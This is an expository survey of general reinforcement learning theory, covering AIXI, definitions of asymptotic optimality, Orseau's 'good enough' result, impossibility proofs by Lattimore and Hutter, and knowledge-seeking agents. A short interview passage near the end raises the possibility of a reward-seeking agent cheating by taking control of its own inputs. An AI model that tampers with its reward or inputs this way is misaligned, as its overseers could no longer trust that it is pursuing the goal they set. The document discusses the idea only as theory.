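# Knowledge-seeking exploration and asymptotic optimality: what the guarantee proves and how weak it is

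## Agents, unknown environments and optimality in the limit

Knowledge-seeking exploration is a strategy in which a learning agent picks the actions from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Any such agent faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploring, which means trying something else that might turn out better. Asymptotic optimality is a long-run standard for handling this trade-off. An agent meets it if, as time goes to infinity, its expected future reward approaches the most that any agent in its position could expect.

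Most work in reinforcement learning studies environments with a convenient structure. General reinforcement learning, also called universal reinforcement learning, drops most of that structure and usually ignores how much computation an agent needs. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the field's central question as, roughly, what counts as optimal behaviour when one assumes as little as possible about the environment.

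### Actions, observations and rewards

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Leike's doctoral thesis on this setting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

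The history, h, is the complete list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, π, maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An environment, ν, assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. Because these probabilities can depend on the whole history, an environment may respond to a button the agent pressed a thousand steps ago. The true environment, μ, is the one the agent is in.

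In this model, the agent is outside its world, sending it actions and receiving observations from it. This is accurate for a chess program. Leike concedes that it is often false of real machines, which are part of the world they act on, but uses the model because the theory of agents within their world is underdeveloped.

### Value and the effective horizon

An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, which makes policies hard to compare. The usual remedy is discounting: the reward at step t gets a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite total. Write Γₜ for all the weight remaining from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

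V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the expectation over everything that might happen when the agent follows π in ν from there. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. It looks like bookkeeping, but the theory would be empty without it. The remaining weight shrinks towards zero, so undivided values would shrink with it, and the worst policy imaginable would "converge" to the best. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, remark that this normalisation is what makes convergence of values nontrivial.

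The most common choice is geometric discounting, in which each step's weight is a fixed fraction, the discount factor, of the previous step's. With a discount factor of 0.9, the share of the total weight that remains after k steps is 0.9ᵏ. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which this share first drops to a chosen ε or below. For ε = 0.1 the horizon is 22 steps, since 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109 and 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. Anything that happens later can change the value by at most a tenth. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 230 steps.

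Under geometric discounting the horizon is the same at every step, but other discount functions let it grow. If the weight of step t is 1/t², the horizon for ε = 0.1 is about 9t, so an agent looks about 900 steps ahead at step 100 and about 9,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for such agents partly because people also tend to grow less short-sighted with age, and partly because whether an agent can be asymptotically optimal depends on how its horizon grows.

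### Which environments, and what nobody assumes about them

The agent does not know μ, but the theory assumes that μ belongs to some class of candidate environments. The class of greatest interest contains every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Lattimore and Hutter defend this choice with the Church–Turing thesis, the unprovable but widely held hypothesis that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything that is computable in the intuitive sense. If the thesis applies to physics, the universe is computable, perhaps with some random noise added, and there is no need to consider a larger class. Leike adds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that no evidence points to an incomputable universe, so the assumption is about as mild as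 one of this kind can be.

The setting also drops the other usual simplifying assumptions. In the simplest standard problem, the multi-armed bandit, the agent faces a row of slot machines, and each payout depends only on the lever it has just pulled. In a Markov decision process, the field's standard model, what comes next depends only on the current state and action. Guarantees for such processes typically rely on the agent visiting every state many times. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, which cannot do this because the person it is talking to never returns to the same state as the conversation goes on.

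The agent also has no guarantee that it can recover from its mistakes. Leike contrasts an Atari game, which restarts when the player loses, with a robot that drives off a cliff. The class of computable environments includes both kinds. It also includes environments that behave identically for a million steps and then diverge, so the agent cannot tell them apart before then.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are difficult to prove without simplifying assumptions such as the Markov property.

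### Beliefs, the Bayes mixture and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can represent its beliefs as weights on candidate environments. It assigns each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν) before the first step and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. The new weight, called the posterior, equals the old weight times the observation's probability under ν, divided by the agent's own probability for the observation. The agent computes its own probability from the Bayes mixture ξ, which is the average of all the candidate environments, weighted by its beliefs.

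For example, a box might have one button that lights a lamp with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.4 in environment B. The agent starts with a weight of ½ on each environment, so its mixture assigns probability 0.6 to the lamp lighting when the button is pressed. If the agent presses the button and the lamp lights, the weight of A rises to ½ × 0.8 / 0.6 = ⅔, and the weight of B falls to ⅓.

Spreading prior weight over every computable environment takes more care, because there are infinitely many of them. The standard approach uses a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program. Every computable environment ν has a shortest program on such a machine, and K(ν) is the length of that program in bits. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, which matters because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of zero,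 whatever the evidence. The weight is usually proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of program length halves it, and simple environments start out more credible than complicated ones. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so there are many universal priors.

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value in its mixture ξ. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that finding the best policy for a known environment is conceptually easy, if laborious. His main idea was to replace the unknown environment μ with ξ and do the same calculation. The agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because the calculation already favours trying something new when it has a good enough chance of increasing reward. In this sense, according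 to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI implicitly resolves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

AIXI is an idealisation that no computer can run, since its prior and its policy are incomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats it as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, and Hutter claimed there are strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But AIXI is defined to maximise reward averaged over its own prior beliefs, which does not by itself show that it will eventually do well in the environment it actually inhabits.

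### Measuring what an observation teaches

Two quantities from information theory make "learning" measurable. The entropy of a set of beliefs says how uncertain they are. For weights p₁, p₂, … it is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits. The agent with the lamp starts with weights of ½ and ½, an entropy of exactly 1 bit. After the lamp lights, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓ and the entropy is about 0.918 bits.

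The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of weights p and q:

KL(p, q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + …

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With the new beliefs as p and the old as q, it measures how much an observation has changed the agent's beliefs, which is the observation's information gain. For the lit lamp, the gain is ⅔ log₂(4/3) + ⅓ log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.082 bits. If the lamp had stayed dark, the weights would have become ¼ and ¾ and the gain would have been about 0.189 bits. In this example, the less likely outcome, darkness, would have given the larger gain.

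KL divergence is not a distance, because the order of its two arguments matters. If an observation rules out B, changing the weights from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0, the information gain is 1 bit. With the arguments swapped, the divergence is infinite.

If the prior has finite entropy, the total information the agent can expect to gain over its whole life is also finite. Cohen and colleagues ensure that the entropy is finite by using a slightly steeper universal prior, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some small positive ε.

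### Three ways of being optimal in the limit

No agent can be optimal from the first step in every environment, because it has to learn which environment it is in. The time this takes depends on the environment, so a fixed deadline would not work either. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that, for this reason, we can sensibly judge performance over so wide a class only in the limit.

Let Vₘₐₓ(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy achieves in the true environment after history h. The agent's shortfall at step t is

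Δₜ = Vₘₐₓ(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h),

where h is the history before step t. Lattimore and Hutter gave the first formal definitions of strong and weak asymptotic optimality, for environments without randomness. Later work extended them to random environments and added a version in mean. In each case a single policy has to satisfy the condition in every environment of the class:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: Δₜ → 0 with probability 1.
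- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Δₜ] → 0.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1.

"With probability 1" allows exceptional histories, such as a fair coin landing heads for ever, provided that their combined probability is zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) also lists a version "in probability": for any fixed threshold, the chance that Δₜ exceeds it goes to zero. Because Δₜ always lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to optimality in mean. The names vary somewhat between papers. Aslanides and colleagues describe the weak kind as convergence "in mean", but their formula averages over time rather than over possible histories.

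Strong optimality implies both of the others, but neither converse holds. If the gaps go to zero, so do their running averages, and because no gap is larger than 1, so do their expectations.

An example from Leike's thesis shows how a weakly optimal agent can keep making mistakes forever. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The agent pulls the good lever except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With a discount of 0.9, each bad pull loses a tenth of the total value available at that step, so Δₜ is at least 0.1 at every power of two. Since there are infinitely many powers of two, Δₜ does not converge to zero and the agent is not strongly optimal. Nothing in the example is random, so the expected gap equals the actual gap, and the agent is not optimal in mean either.

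The average gap still goes to zero, which is all that weak optimality requires. Each mistake also lowers the value at the steps leading up to it, but in total it adds less than 1 to the sum of the gaps. The first thousand steps contain ten mistakes, so the average gap over them is at most about 0.01. The first million contain twenty, so the average is at most 0.00002.

An agent can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. One example divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. The gap is 1 throughout the n-th block with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap in the n-th block is 1/n, which goes to zero. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound and the blocks are independent, so with probability 1 the gap is 1 in infinitely many blocks. At the end of each of those blocks, the gap has been 1 for more than half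 the agent's life. Leike treats weak optimality and optimality in mean as incomparable.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak definition looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could require serious errors to be much rarer than a vanishing fraction of all steps. They chose the loosest version of this form that still seemed to make sense because they thought an agent must be free to keep making some errors to learn the true environment. Their definitions are still used, for example in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which proves that a new kind of agent is strongly optimal up to a tolerance ε.

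Both terms of Δₜ start from the same history h, which the agent itself has produced. The definition therefore compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from its current position, not with what a well-informed agent would have earned from the beginning. Suppose the first action is a choice between two doors that lock behind the agent, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0.3. An agent that takes the second door has a gap of zero from step 2 onwards, because no agent could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noticed when they wrote the definition that even an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal.

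### The question

Leike proves that, for any policy π, a Bayesian agent's estimate V(π, ξ, h) converges to the true value V(π, μ, h) with probability 1 along the history that π generates, as long as the prior gives μ some weight. The result covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent may learn to predict the consequences of that policy perfectly and still be wrong about a better policy that it never tries, and nothing in its experience will correct the error.

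The obvious remedy is exploration. Knowledge-seeking agents, which maximise expected information instead of reward, learn even the consequences of actions they do not take. BayesExp, a reward-seeking agent with phases of knowledge-seeking, uses this ability. The remaining questions are whether such exploration guarantees the kinds of optimality in the limit defined above, and how much that guarantee is worth if it sets no deadline for the agent to do well and counts the agent behind the wrong door as a success.

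## 2000–2011: Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring, and some limits cannot be reached

In his 2004 book on AIXI, Hutter conjectured that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. As Lattimore and Hutter describe it, the conjecture covered every computable environment, including random ones. Under the conjecture, AIXI might keep making mistakes forever, but its average shortfall would go to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead gives the conjecture in the strong form, which is a more demanding claim.

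Even the weak form is false, but it was a reasonable guess. Hutter had already proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions, and does well in any class of environments where some policy can recover from every possible history.

### What AIXI does learn

On-policy convergence means that a Bayesian agent's value estimates converge for the policy it follows. This depends on the probability of any course of events under the mixture ξ being at least w(μ) times its probability under the true environment μ. The bound holds because ξ is a weighted average that includes μ with weight w(μ).

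Suppose the true environment μ is deterministic and has a prior weight of 1/1000. The actual sequence of observations has probability 1 under μ, so it has probability at least 1/1000 under ξ. Its probability under ξ is the product of the probabilities ξ assigns to each observation in turn. Each assigned probability below ½ more than halves this product, and ten halvings would take it below 1/1000. The agent can therefore be wrong in this way at most nine times in an infinite life.

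For random environments, Leike uses a theorem about how probability distributions merge. As the history grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any event in the agent's whole future, not just the next observation, goes to zero with probability 1. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the estimated value of the policy differs from its true value by no more than this largest difference. Hutter's earlier version of the result gave only convergence in mean.

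The agent observes nothing about a lever it never pulls, so it can be wrong about that lever forever without using up any of its nine errors.

### The self-optimising theorem

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved a result that looks much closer to the conjecture. He calls a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …, with πₜ taking over at step t, self-optimising if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of a class. If such a sequence exists, then the Bayes-optimal policy for the class is also self-optimising, even if the agent doesn't know the sequence.

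The proof is short. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture, so its weighted average shortfall cannot be larger than that of πₜ. The true environment contributes w(μ | h) × Δₜ to this average, where w(μ | h) is the posterior weight of μ after history h, and no other contribution is negative. Therefore

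Δₜ ≤ (weighted average shortfall of πₜ) / w(μ | h).

If the true environment μ has a posterior weight of 0.1 and the average shortfall of πₜ is 0.002, the Bayes-optimal agent is within 0.02 of the best possible value. The average shortfall, which is the bound's numerator, goes to zero by assumption. The bound would still be useless if the posterior weight of μ also went to zero, but Hutter shows that, with probability 1, it does not. In the true environment, the expected next value of the ratio w(μ)/w(μ | h) is never above its present value. This makes the ratio a non-negative supermartingale, which converges to a finite limit with probability 1.

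Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. In such an environment, an agent can ignore its past, act at random for a while, estimate how the environment works and then exploit what it has found. For a run of m steps, Hutter lets the random phase last about m^(2/3) steps. In a run of a million steps, that is 10,000 steps, or 1%. The estimation error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of trials, so it is also about 1%, ignoring constants that depend on the environment.

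With discounting, the same argument works if the effective horizon grows without limit, because the random phase can then grow too and still take up a vanishing share of the horizon. The horizon grows this way under the discount 1/k² but stays bounded under geometric discounting. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic enough prior can keep the Bayes-optimal agent from the best policy even in these forgiving environments.

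The difficulty is that the policies πₜ have to do well starting from whatever history the agent has actually produced. Hutter remarks that the action history of the Bayes-optimal agent is hard to characterise, so in practice one has to prove the condition for all action histories. This is no harder for ergodic processes, since πₜ starts from scratch anyway. It is impossible for the class of all computable environments, because some mistakes are irreversible and some histories contain none of the information that a later policy would need.

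Leike writes that a later statement of the theorem caused a lot of confusion because it was not explicit on this point. In his reading, π is an exploration policy that produces the history. If π explores enough, a Bayesian agent can learn enough from that history to act well. But the theorem does not show that a Bayesian agent choosing its own actions will produce such a history. Lattimore and Hutter similarly note that success on every history is a substantially stronger requirement than strong asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the histories that the agent's own policy generates.

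### The "good enough" effect

Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike states the result for any class that contains all computable environments and any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives each of them some weight. The class then contains an environment in which, with probability 1, the agent's shortfall is exactly ½ at every step after some step t₀.

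An agent with a constant gap of ½ fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality.

The proof starts with a harmless environment, μ, with two actions, called "stay" and "leave" here. Staying gives a reward of ½ every time. Leaving sends the agent on an excursion that gives no reward and eventually brings it back. Later excursions last longer, because one that begins at step t continues until only a share 1/t of the reward weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, an excursion lasts 44 steps if it begins at step 100 and 88 steps if it begins at step 10,000. The best policy in μ is to always stay, and its value is ½.

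Suppose AIXI leaves infinitely often. Whenever it leaves at step t, the true value of its policy at that step is at most 1/t. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of this value approaches the true value, so at late departures the estimate must also be close to zero.

But the estimate cannot get that low. μ is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to everything that happens, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Always staying is worth ½ in μ, so it is worth at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture, so its estimate of its own policy's value is also at least w(μ)/2.

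Suppose w(μ) is 0.02, so the floor is 0.01. From step 200 onwards, the true value at a departure is at most 0.005. Once the error in AIXI's estimate is also below 0.005, a departure would require an estimate below the 0.01 floor, which is impossible, so AIXI stops leaving. Let t₀ be a step after its last excursion.

A second environment, ν, behaves exactly like μ until t₀. From then on, leaving gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. AIXI sees the same history in ν as in μ, so its beliefs and actions are also the same. It therefore stays and receives ½ per step, when it could receive 1 per step by leaving. Although AIXI is incomputable, ν is computable, because t₀ is a whole number that a program can contain.

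Orseau calls this the good enough effect. It occurs even though AIXI never rules ν out. The environment ν also predicts everything AIXI sees, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight, but that weight is too small to justify an excursion. As a rough example, suppose an agent assigns 90% to "leaving gives no reward for a long time" and 10% to "leaving now gives a reward of 1 forever". Leaving is worth little more than 0.1 and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. Staying gives it no evidence about which hypothesis is right, so it makes the same choice next time.

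Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in a principled way. *From AGI to ASI* presents it as natural that AIXI, unlike agents that get a bonus for novelty, stops exploring when it is certain enough. Both descriptions are fair, because AIXI maximises an average in which an environment like ν counts for very little, whereas asymptotic optimality counts every environment in the class equally, however improbable. Orseau showed that an agent built to maximise the average is not automatically asymptotically optimal.

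The good enough effect occurs under every prior that gives all computable environments some weight, so the theorem is stronger than *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests when it attributes AIXI's failure to the possibility of choosing a bad universal prior. Bad priors can also make AIXI behave much worse than the good enough effect does.

### Why exploration can never end

The construction of ν works against any agent that stops exploring, Bayesian or not. The designer of the environment can wait until the agent stops and then put something better where it no longer looks. Leike gives a family of environments that also shows how long each period of exploration has to last.

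A numerical version uses a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which give an effective horizon of 22 steps. One action gives a reward of 0.05 each time. The other leads into a corridor of 21 steps with no reward. In environment ν∞, there is never any reward at the end of the corridor. In environment νₖ, defined for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, a place at the end gives a reward of 1 at every step, but only to an agent that enters the corridor at step k or later.

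Once the corridor is open, walking down it is worth 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109, more than twice the 0.05 from staying outside. An agent that turns back after 20 steps learns nothing, because all the environments look the same up to that point. An agent that enters at step 1,000 and finds nothing at the end can rule out ν₁ to ν₁₀₀₀, but infinitely many candidates remain, so it has to keep returning to walk the whole corridor forever. If it ever stops for good, in some νₖ the corridor will open afterwards, and the agent will lose about 0.059 at every step from then on.

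The agent must look as far as its horizon infinitely often, but it need not look much further. If the true environment is ν∞, each of these walks is wasted and reduces the agent's value by about 0.045 when it sets out.

In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter worked out whether an agent can be optimal despite endless waste of this kind. They considered only deterministic environments, since these were already hard enough to be interesting. In most of their impossibility proofs, they assume that a policy is optimal and find an environment in which its optimality limits how much it can explore. They then build another environment that looks the same to this policy, but where exploring more would have earned more reward.

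### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

The agent has two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up gives a reward of ½ and down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value at the start of a run of three downs is at most ½ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36, while the best possible value is ½. If such runs kept occurring forever, the gap would exceed ⅛ infinitely often and would not go to zero. So for a strongly optimal policy there must be a step T after which no such runs occur.

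The second environment is the same as the first until T. After that, up still gives a reward of ½ and down still gives 0, except that the third down in a row gives 1, and so does every down after it. The policy never plays three downs in a row after T, so it never observes the higher reward and gets at most ½ per step. A policy that plays only down gets 0 for two steps and then 1 forever, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The gap is at least 0.31 at every step after T, so the policy is not optimal, contrary to the assumption.

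Lattimore and Hutter prove this for every computable discount function, with a permanent gap of at least ¼. The run's length depends on the discount, because the run must account for just over a quarter of the remaining reward weight. As in Orseau's proof, the policy need not be computable, because the second environment only has to contain the number T.

They summarise the result as showing that strong optimality essentially forces exploration to stop, after which the environment can change unnoticed. Leike emphasises that the theorem holds only for deterministic policies. An agent that randomises before every action can keep its expected loss small at each step and still occasionally produce a full run of exploratory actions. Later agents used this approach.

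### No computable policy is even weakly optimal

Weak optimality allows infinitely many bad mistakes, so the argument about runs of downs no longer works, but an even simpler argument works for computable policies. Given a computable policy π, define an environment that calculates what π would do next and gives a reward of 0 if the agent does that and 1 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. The optimal value in it is always 1 and the value of π is always 0, so the average gap is 1, the largest possible.

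The argument does not apply to AIXI, because an environment that had to calculate AIXI's next action would be incomputable and so fall outside the class. Orseau therefore needed a different proof.

Lattimore and Hutter think this result should worry someone who wants to build an agent less than it seems to. An environment in which a given policy fails is roughly as complex as the policy and has to be designed specifically for it, and the world does not generally appear to work like that. An exception is an environment that contains another learning agent, where each agent might need to keep becoming more complex than the other. They also point out that the result does not rule out programs with access to true random numbers, although they thought it unlikely that such a program would succeed. A computable agent with random numbers can succeed in smaller classes of environments if a program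 can list all the environments in the class. One such class, which is quite large, consists of the Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

### Some agents look too far ahead

The remaining impossibility result concerns how far ahead an agent looks. Suppose step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). This equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step t onwards sum to Γₜ = 1/t, and half of that weight lies before step 2t. To cover half of the remaining weight, an agent with this discount must look about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and about a million steps ahead at step 1,000,000.

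Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discount. Up again gives a reward of ½, but down now gives ¼, so each step of exploring loses only ¼. Suppose the agent plays down from step 1,000 to step 2,000. Between steps 1,000 and 1,500, enough of the loss is still ahead that the agent's value is more than 1/16 below the best possible. Those 500 steps are a quarter of the first 2,000, so its average gap by step 2,000 is at least 1/64.

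The same figure holds for a trial from step t to step 2t, however large t is. The average gap therefore cannot go to zero if the agent makes infinitely many such trials, so a weakly optimal policy can make only finitely many.

The second environment rewards the trial that the agent has given up. After the last trial, down still pays ¼, but once an agent has played down at every step from some t to 2t, down pays 1 forever. The policy never does this, so its value stays at or below ½. Always playing down is worth at least ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = ⅝, because half of the weight falls in the trial and half comes after it. From some point on, the gap is therefore at least ⅛ at every step.

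Under geometric discounting a trial has a fixed length, so an agent can make infinitely many trials while the share of its time spent on them shrinks to zero. Here a single trial is as long as all the time before it, and making trials rarer does not help. Lattimore and Hutter believed that the result would extend to any horizon that grows in proportion to time. Leike cites a similar, later theorem of Lattimore's, which shows that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal unless the horizon grows more slowly than time.

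Hutter's self-optimising theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes requires the effective horizon to grow, and the discount 1/(k(k+1)) meets this condition. This discount lets a Bayes-optimal agent succeed in those environments, yet under the same discount no deterministic policy can succeed across all computable environments. A growing horizon helps when a fixed number of steps is enough to explore everything, but it hurts when the environment can require a trial as long as the horizon.

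Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting, in a class containing only environments whose total reward is at most 1. All of the impossibility results still hold in this setting, but their one positive result does not.

### An agent that explores in bursts

The positive result is an agent that is weakly optimal, with probability 1, in every deterministic computable environment under geometric discounting. It uses a numbered list of all these environments. At each step it finds the first one on the list consistent with everything it has seen, and normally takes the best action for that environment. But at step n, with probability 1/n, it starts exploring for about log n steps, choosing each action by a coin flip.

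The probabilities 1, ½, ⅓, … add up to infinity, so the bursts never stop. Burst length, log n, grows without limit, so the bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon. The agent still explores very little. With natural logarithms, it can expect about 14 bursts in its first million steps, with roughly a hundred exploratory actions in all.

The proof begins with the agent's working hypothesis, the first consistent environment on the list. An environment that makes a wrong prediction never becomes consistent again, so the agent only moves down the list. It never moves past the true environment μ, which makes no wrong predictions. The agent therefore changes its hypothesis only finitely many times and settles permanently on some environment ν, which need not be μ.

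Suppose the agent settles on a ν whose best policy does badly in μ, so that the average loss from following it does not go to zero. Then there are many steps at which the best policy for μ would do noticeably better within one effective horizon. At each of these steps, ν must be wrong about what would happen if the agent followed that better policy, because otherwise the agent, planning with ν, would already be doing something as good. If the agent instead followed the best policy for μ for one whole horizon from any of these steps, it would see ν's predictions fail.

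The bursts do this by chance. These steps are common enough that, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin at one of them. If the horizon is h steps, the coin flips match the best policy for μ throughout a burst with probability 2^−(h+1). This is about one in eight million for a horizon of 22 steps, but under geometric discounting it is the same for every burst, so with infinitely many attempts, one succeeds with probability 1. That would eliminate ν, contradicting the assumption that the agent had settled on it for good. So the best policy for ν must do as well as the best policy for μ, on average and in the limit. The agent follows the best policy for ν at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, so its own average gap also goes to zero.

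The agent needs to explore in bursts of growing length, not just through single random actions. Lattimore and Hutter note that without such bursts, one could again build environments like the ones above, which reward only a long unbroken trial. They expected the construction to also work, with correspondingly longer bursts, for horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of time.

Nobody can run this agent, because no program can list all computable environments or find the first consistent one. It would also be very slow, needing something like 10¹⁹ steps to take its first thousand exploratory actions. Most of those actions would be wasted, because coin flips don't depend on what the agent already knows.

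The proof also depends on the environment being deterministic, where one failed prediction rules out a hypothesis. In a random environment, an unexpected observation usually counts against a hypothesis without refuting it. Lattimore and Hutter thought an extension to random environments was possible but would be messy. They also believed that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in similar bursts, but left the proof as an open problem.

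## 2011–2013: Agents that seek knowledge and what they are proved to learn

In 2011, the same year as Lattimore and Hutter's coin-flipping agent, Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to learn. It works out which actions would teach it the most and takes them.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because it relies on a "teacher" to define its rewards, and that it can settle into suboptimal behaviour, as he had shown the year before. He placed his own agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which predicts using a universal prior but takes no actions. The new agent keeps AIXI's mixture ξ and its way of planning ahead, but replaces reward with a measure of knowledge.

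In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Orseau why a knowledge-seeking agent would not cheat by taking control of its own inputs, as a reward-seeking agent might. Orseau answered that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it would already know anything it planted in its environment for itself to find. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

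### Looking for surprises

The 2011 agent seeks observations to which its mixture ξ assigns low probability. One version gives an observation e a utility of −ξ(e), and the other gives it −log₂ ξ(e). Aslanides and colleagues name these knowledge-seeking agents (KSAs) Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA after the formulas for their expected utility. The first formula contains the sum of the squared probabilities, and the second is the Shannon entropy of the next observation.

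In a class of deterministic environments, the knowledge gained from an observation equals the surprise of seeing it. Each candidate environment predicts exactly one observation, so ξ(e) is the total weight of the candidates that predicted e. Observing e rules out the others, and Bayes' rule divides the weight of each remaining candidate by ξ(e). The KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new is therefore −log₂ ξ(e), which is the utility of Shannon-KSA.

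Suppose there are four equally likely environments. One button shows a red light in one of them and a green light in the other three. Red would rule out three environments and give 2 bits of information, but it has only a ¼ chance. Green would rule out one environment and give 0.415 bits, so the button gives 0.811 bits on average. A second button shows red in two environments and green in the other two, so it always gives 1 bit. The agent presses the second button, for the same reason that a good player of Twenty Questions asks questions that split the possibilities in half.

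In this setting, the agent's total surprise is limited. If the true environment μ has a prior weight of 1/1000, the total is less than 10 bits, even if the agent runs forever. The same argument limits a Bayesian agent to nine bad predictions.

### Optimality measured in knowledge

Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, or certain ways of weighting the near and distant future. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), gives the same result. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the result is that the agent's value converges to the optimal value with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

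"Value" means expected knowledge, not expected reward. The theorem compares the agent with the policy that would learn the most after the same history. Once there is nothing left to learn about the environment, every policy is optimal by this standard, including one that earns no reward.

This result is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal, even though a knowledge-seeking agent needs no randomness. Their proof depends on exploration reducing reward, which is why a strongly optimal reward-seeker has to stop playing long runs of "down". A knowledge-seeking agent loses nothing by playing "down" unless "up" would teach it more, so its goal never forces it to stop exploring.

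### Noise that passes for knowledge

Equating surprise with knowledge fails once environments can be random. Take two equally likely environments, A and B, and two actions, α and β. In A, action α always gives the observation 1. In B, it gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Action β gives the result of a fair coin flip in both.

Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in. The mixture gives α a ¾ chance of producing 1, so the entropy of its outcome is 0.811 bits. The entropy of β is 1 bit, so Shannon-KSA chooses β and learns nothing. It keeps choosing β because the coin is just as unpredictable after a million flips. Planning further ahead does not help, since an observation with two possible values can have at most 1 bit of entropy, and β already offers that at every step. Square-KSA also chooses β, because its expected utility is −0.625 for α and −0.5 for β.

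The information gain ranks the actions the other way round:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | New weights of A and B | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | ¾ | ⅔ and ⅓ | 0.082 bits |
| α | 0 | ¼ | 0 and 1 | 1 bit |
| β | 1 | ½ | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| β | 0 | ½ | ½ and ½ | 0 |

On average, α gives ¾ × 0.082 + ¼ × 1 ≈ 0.311 bits of information. The other 0.5 bits of its entropy are noise, the average uncertainty that would remain even if the environment were known, because α is perfectly predictable in A and a fair coin flip in B.

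In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well consider this self-delusion. This is a large concession, given his argument that nobody can fake knowledge. A television with a thousand pixels, each randomly black or white, produces 1,000 bits of surprise per picture. The agent could learn less than 10 bits in total from the deterministic world above, so even a small amount of noise can produce more surprise than everything else there is to learn.

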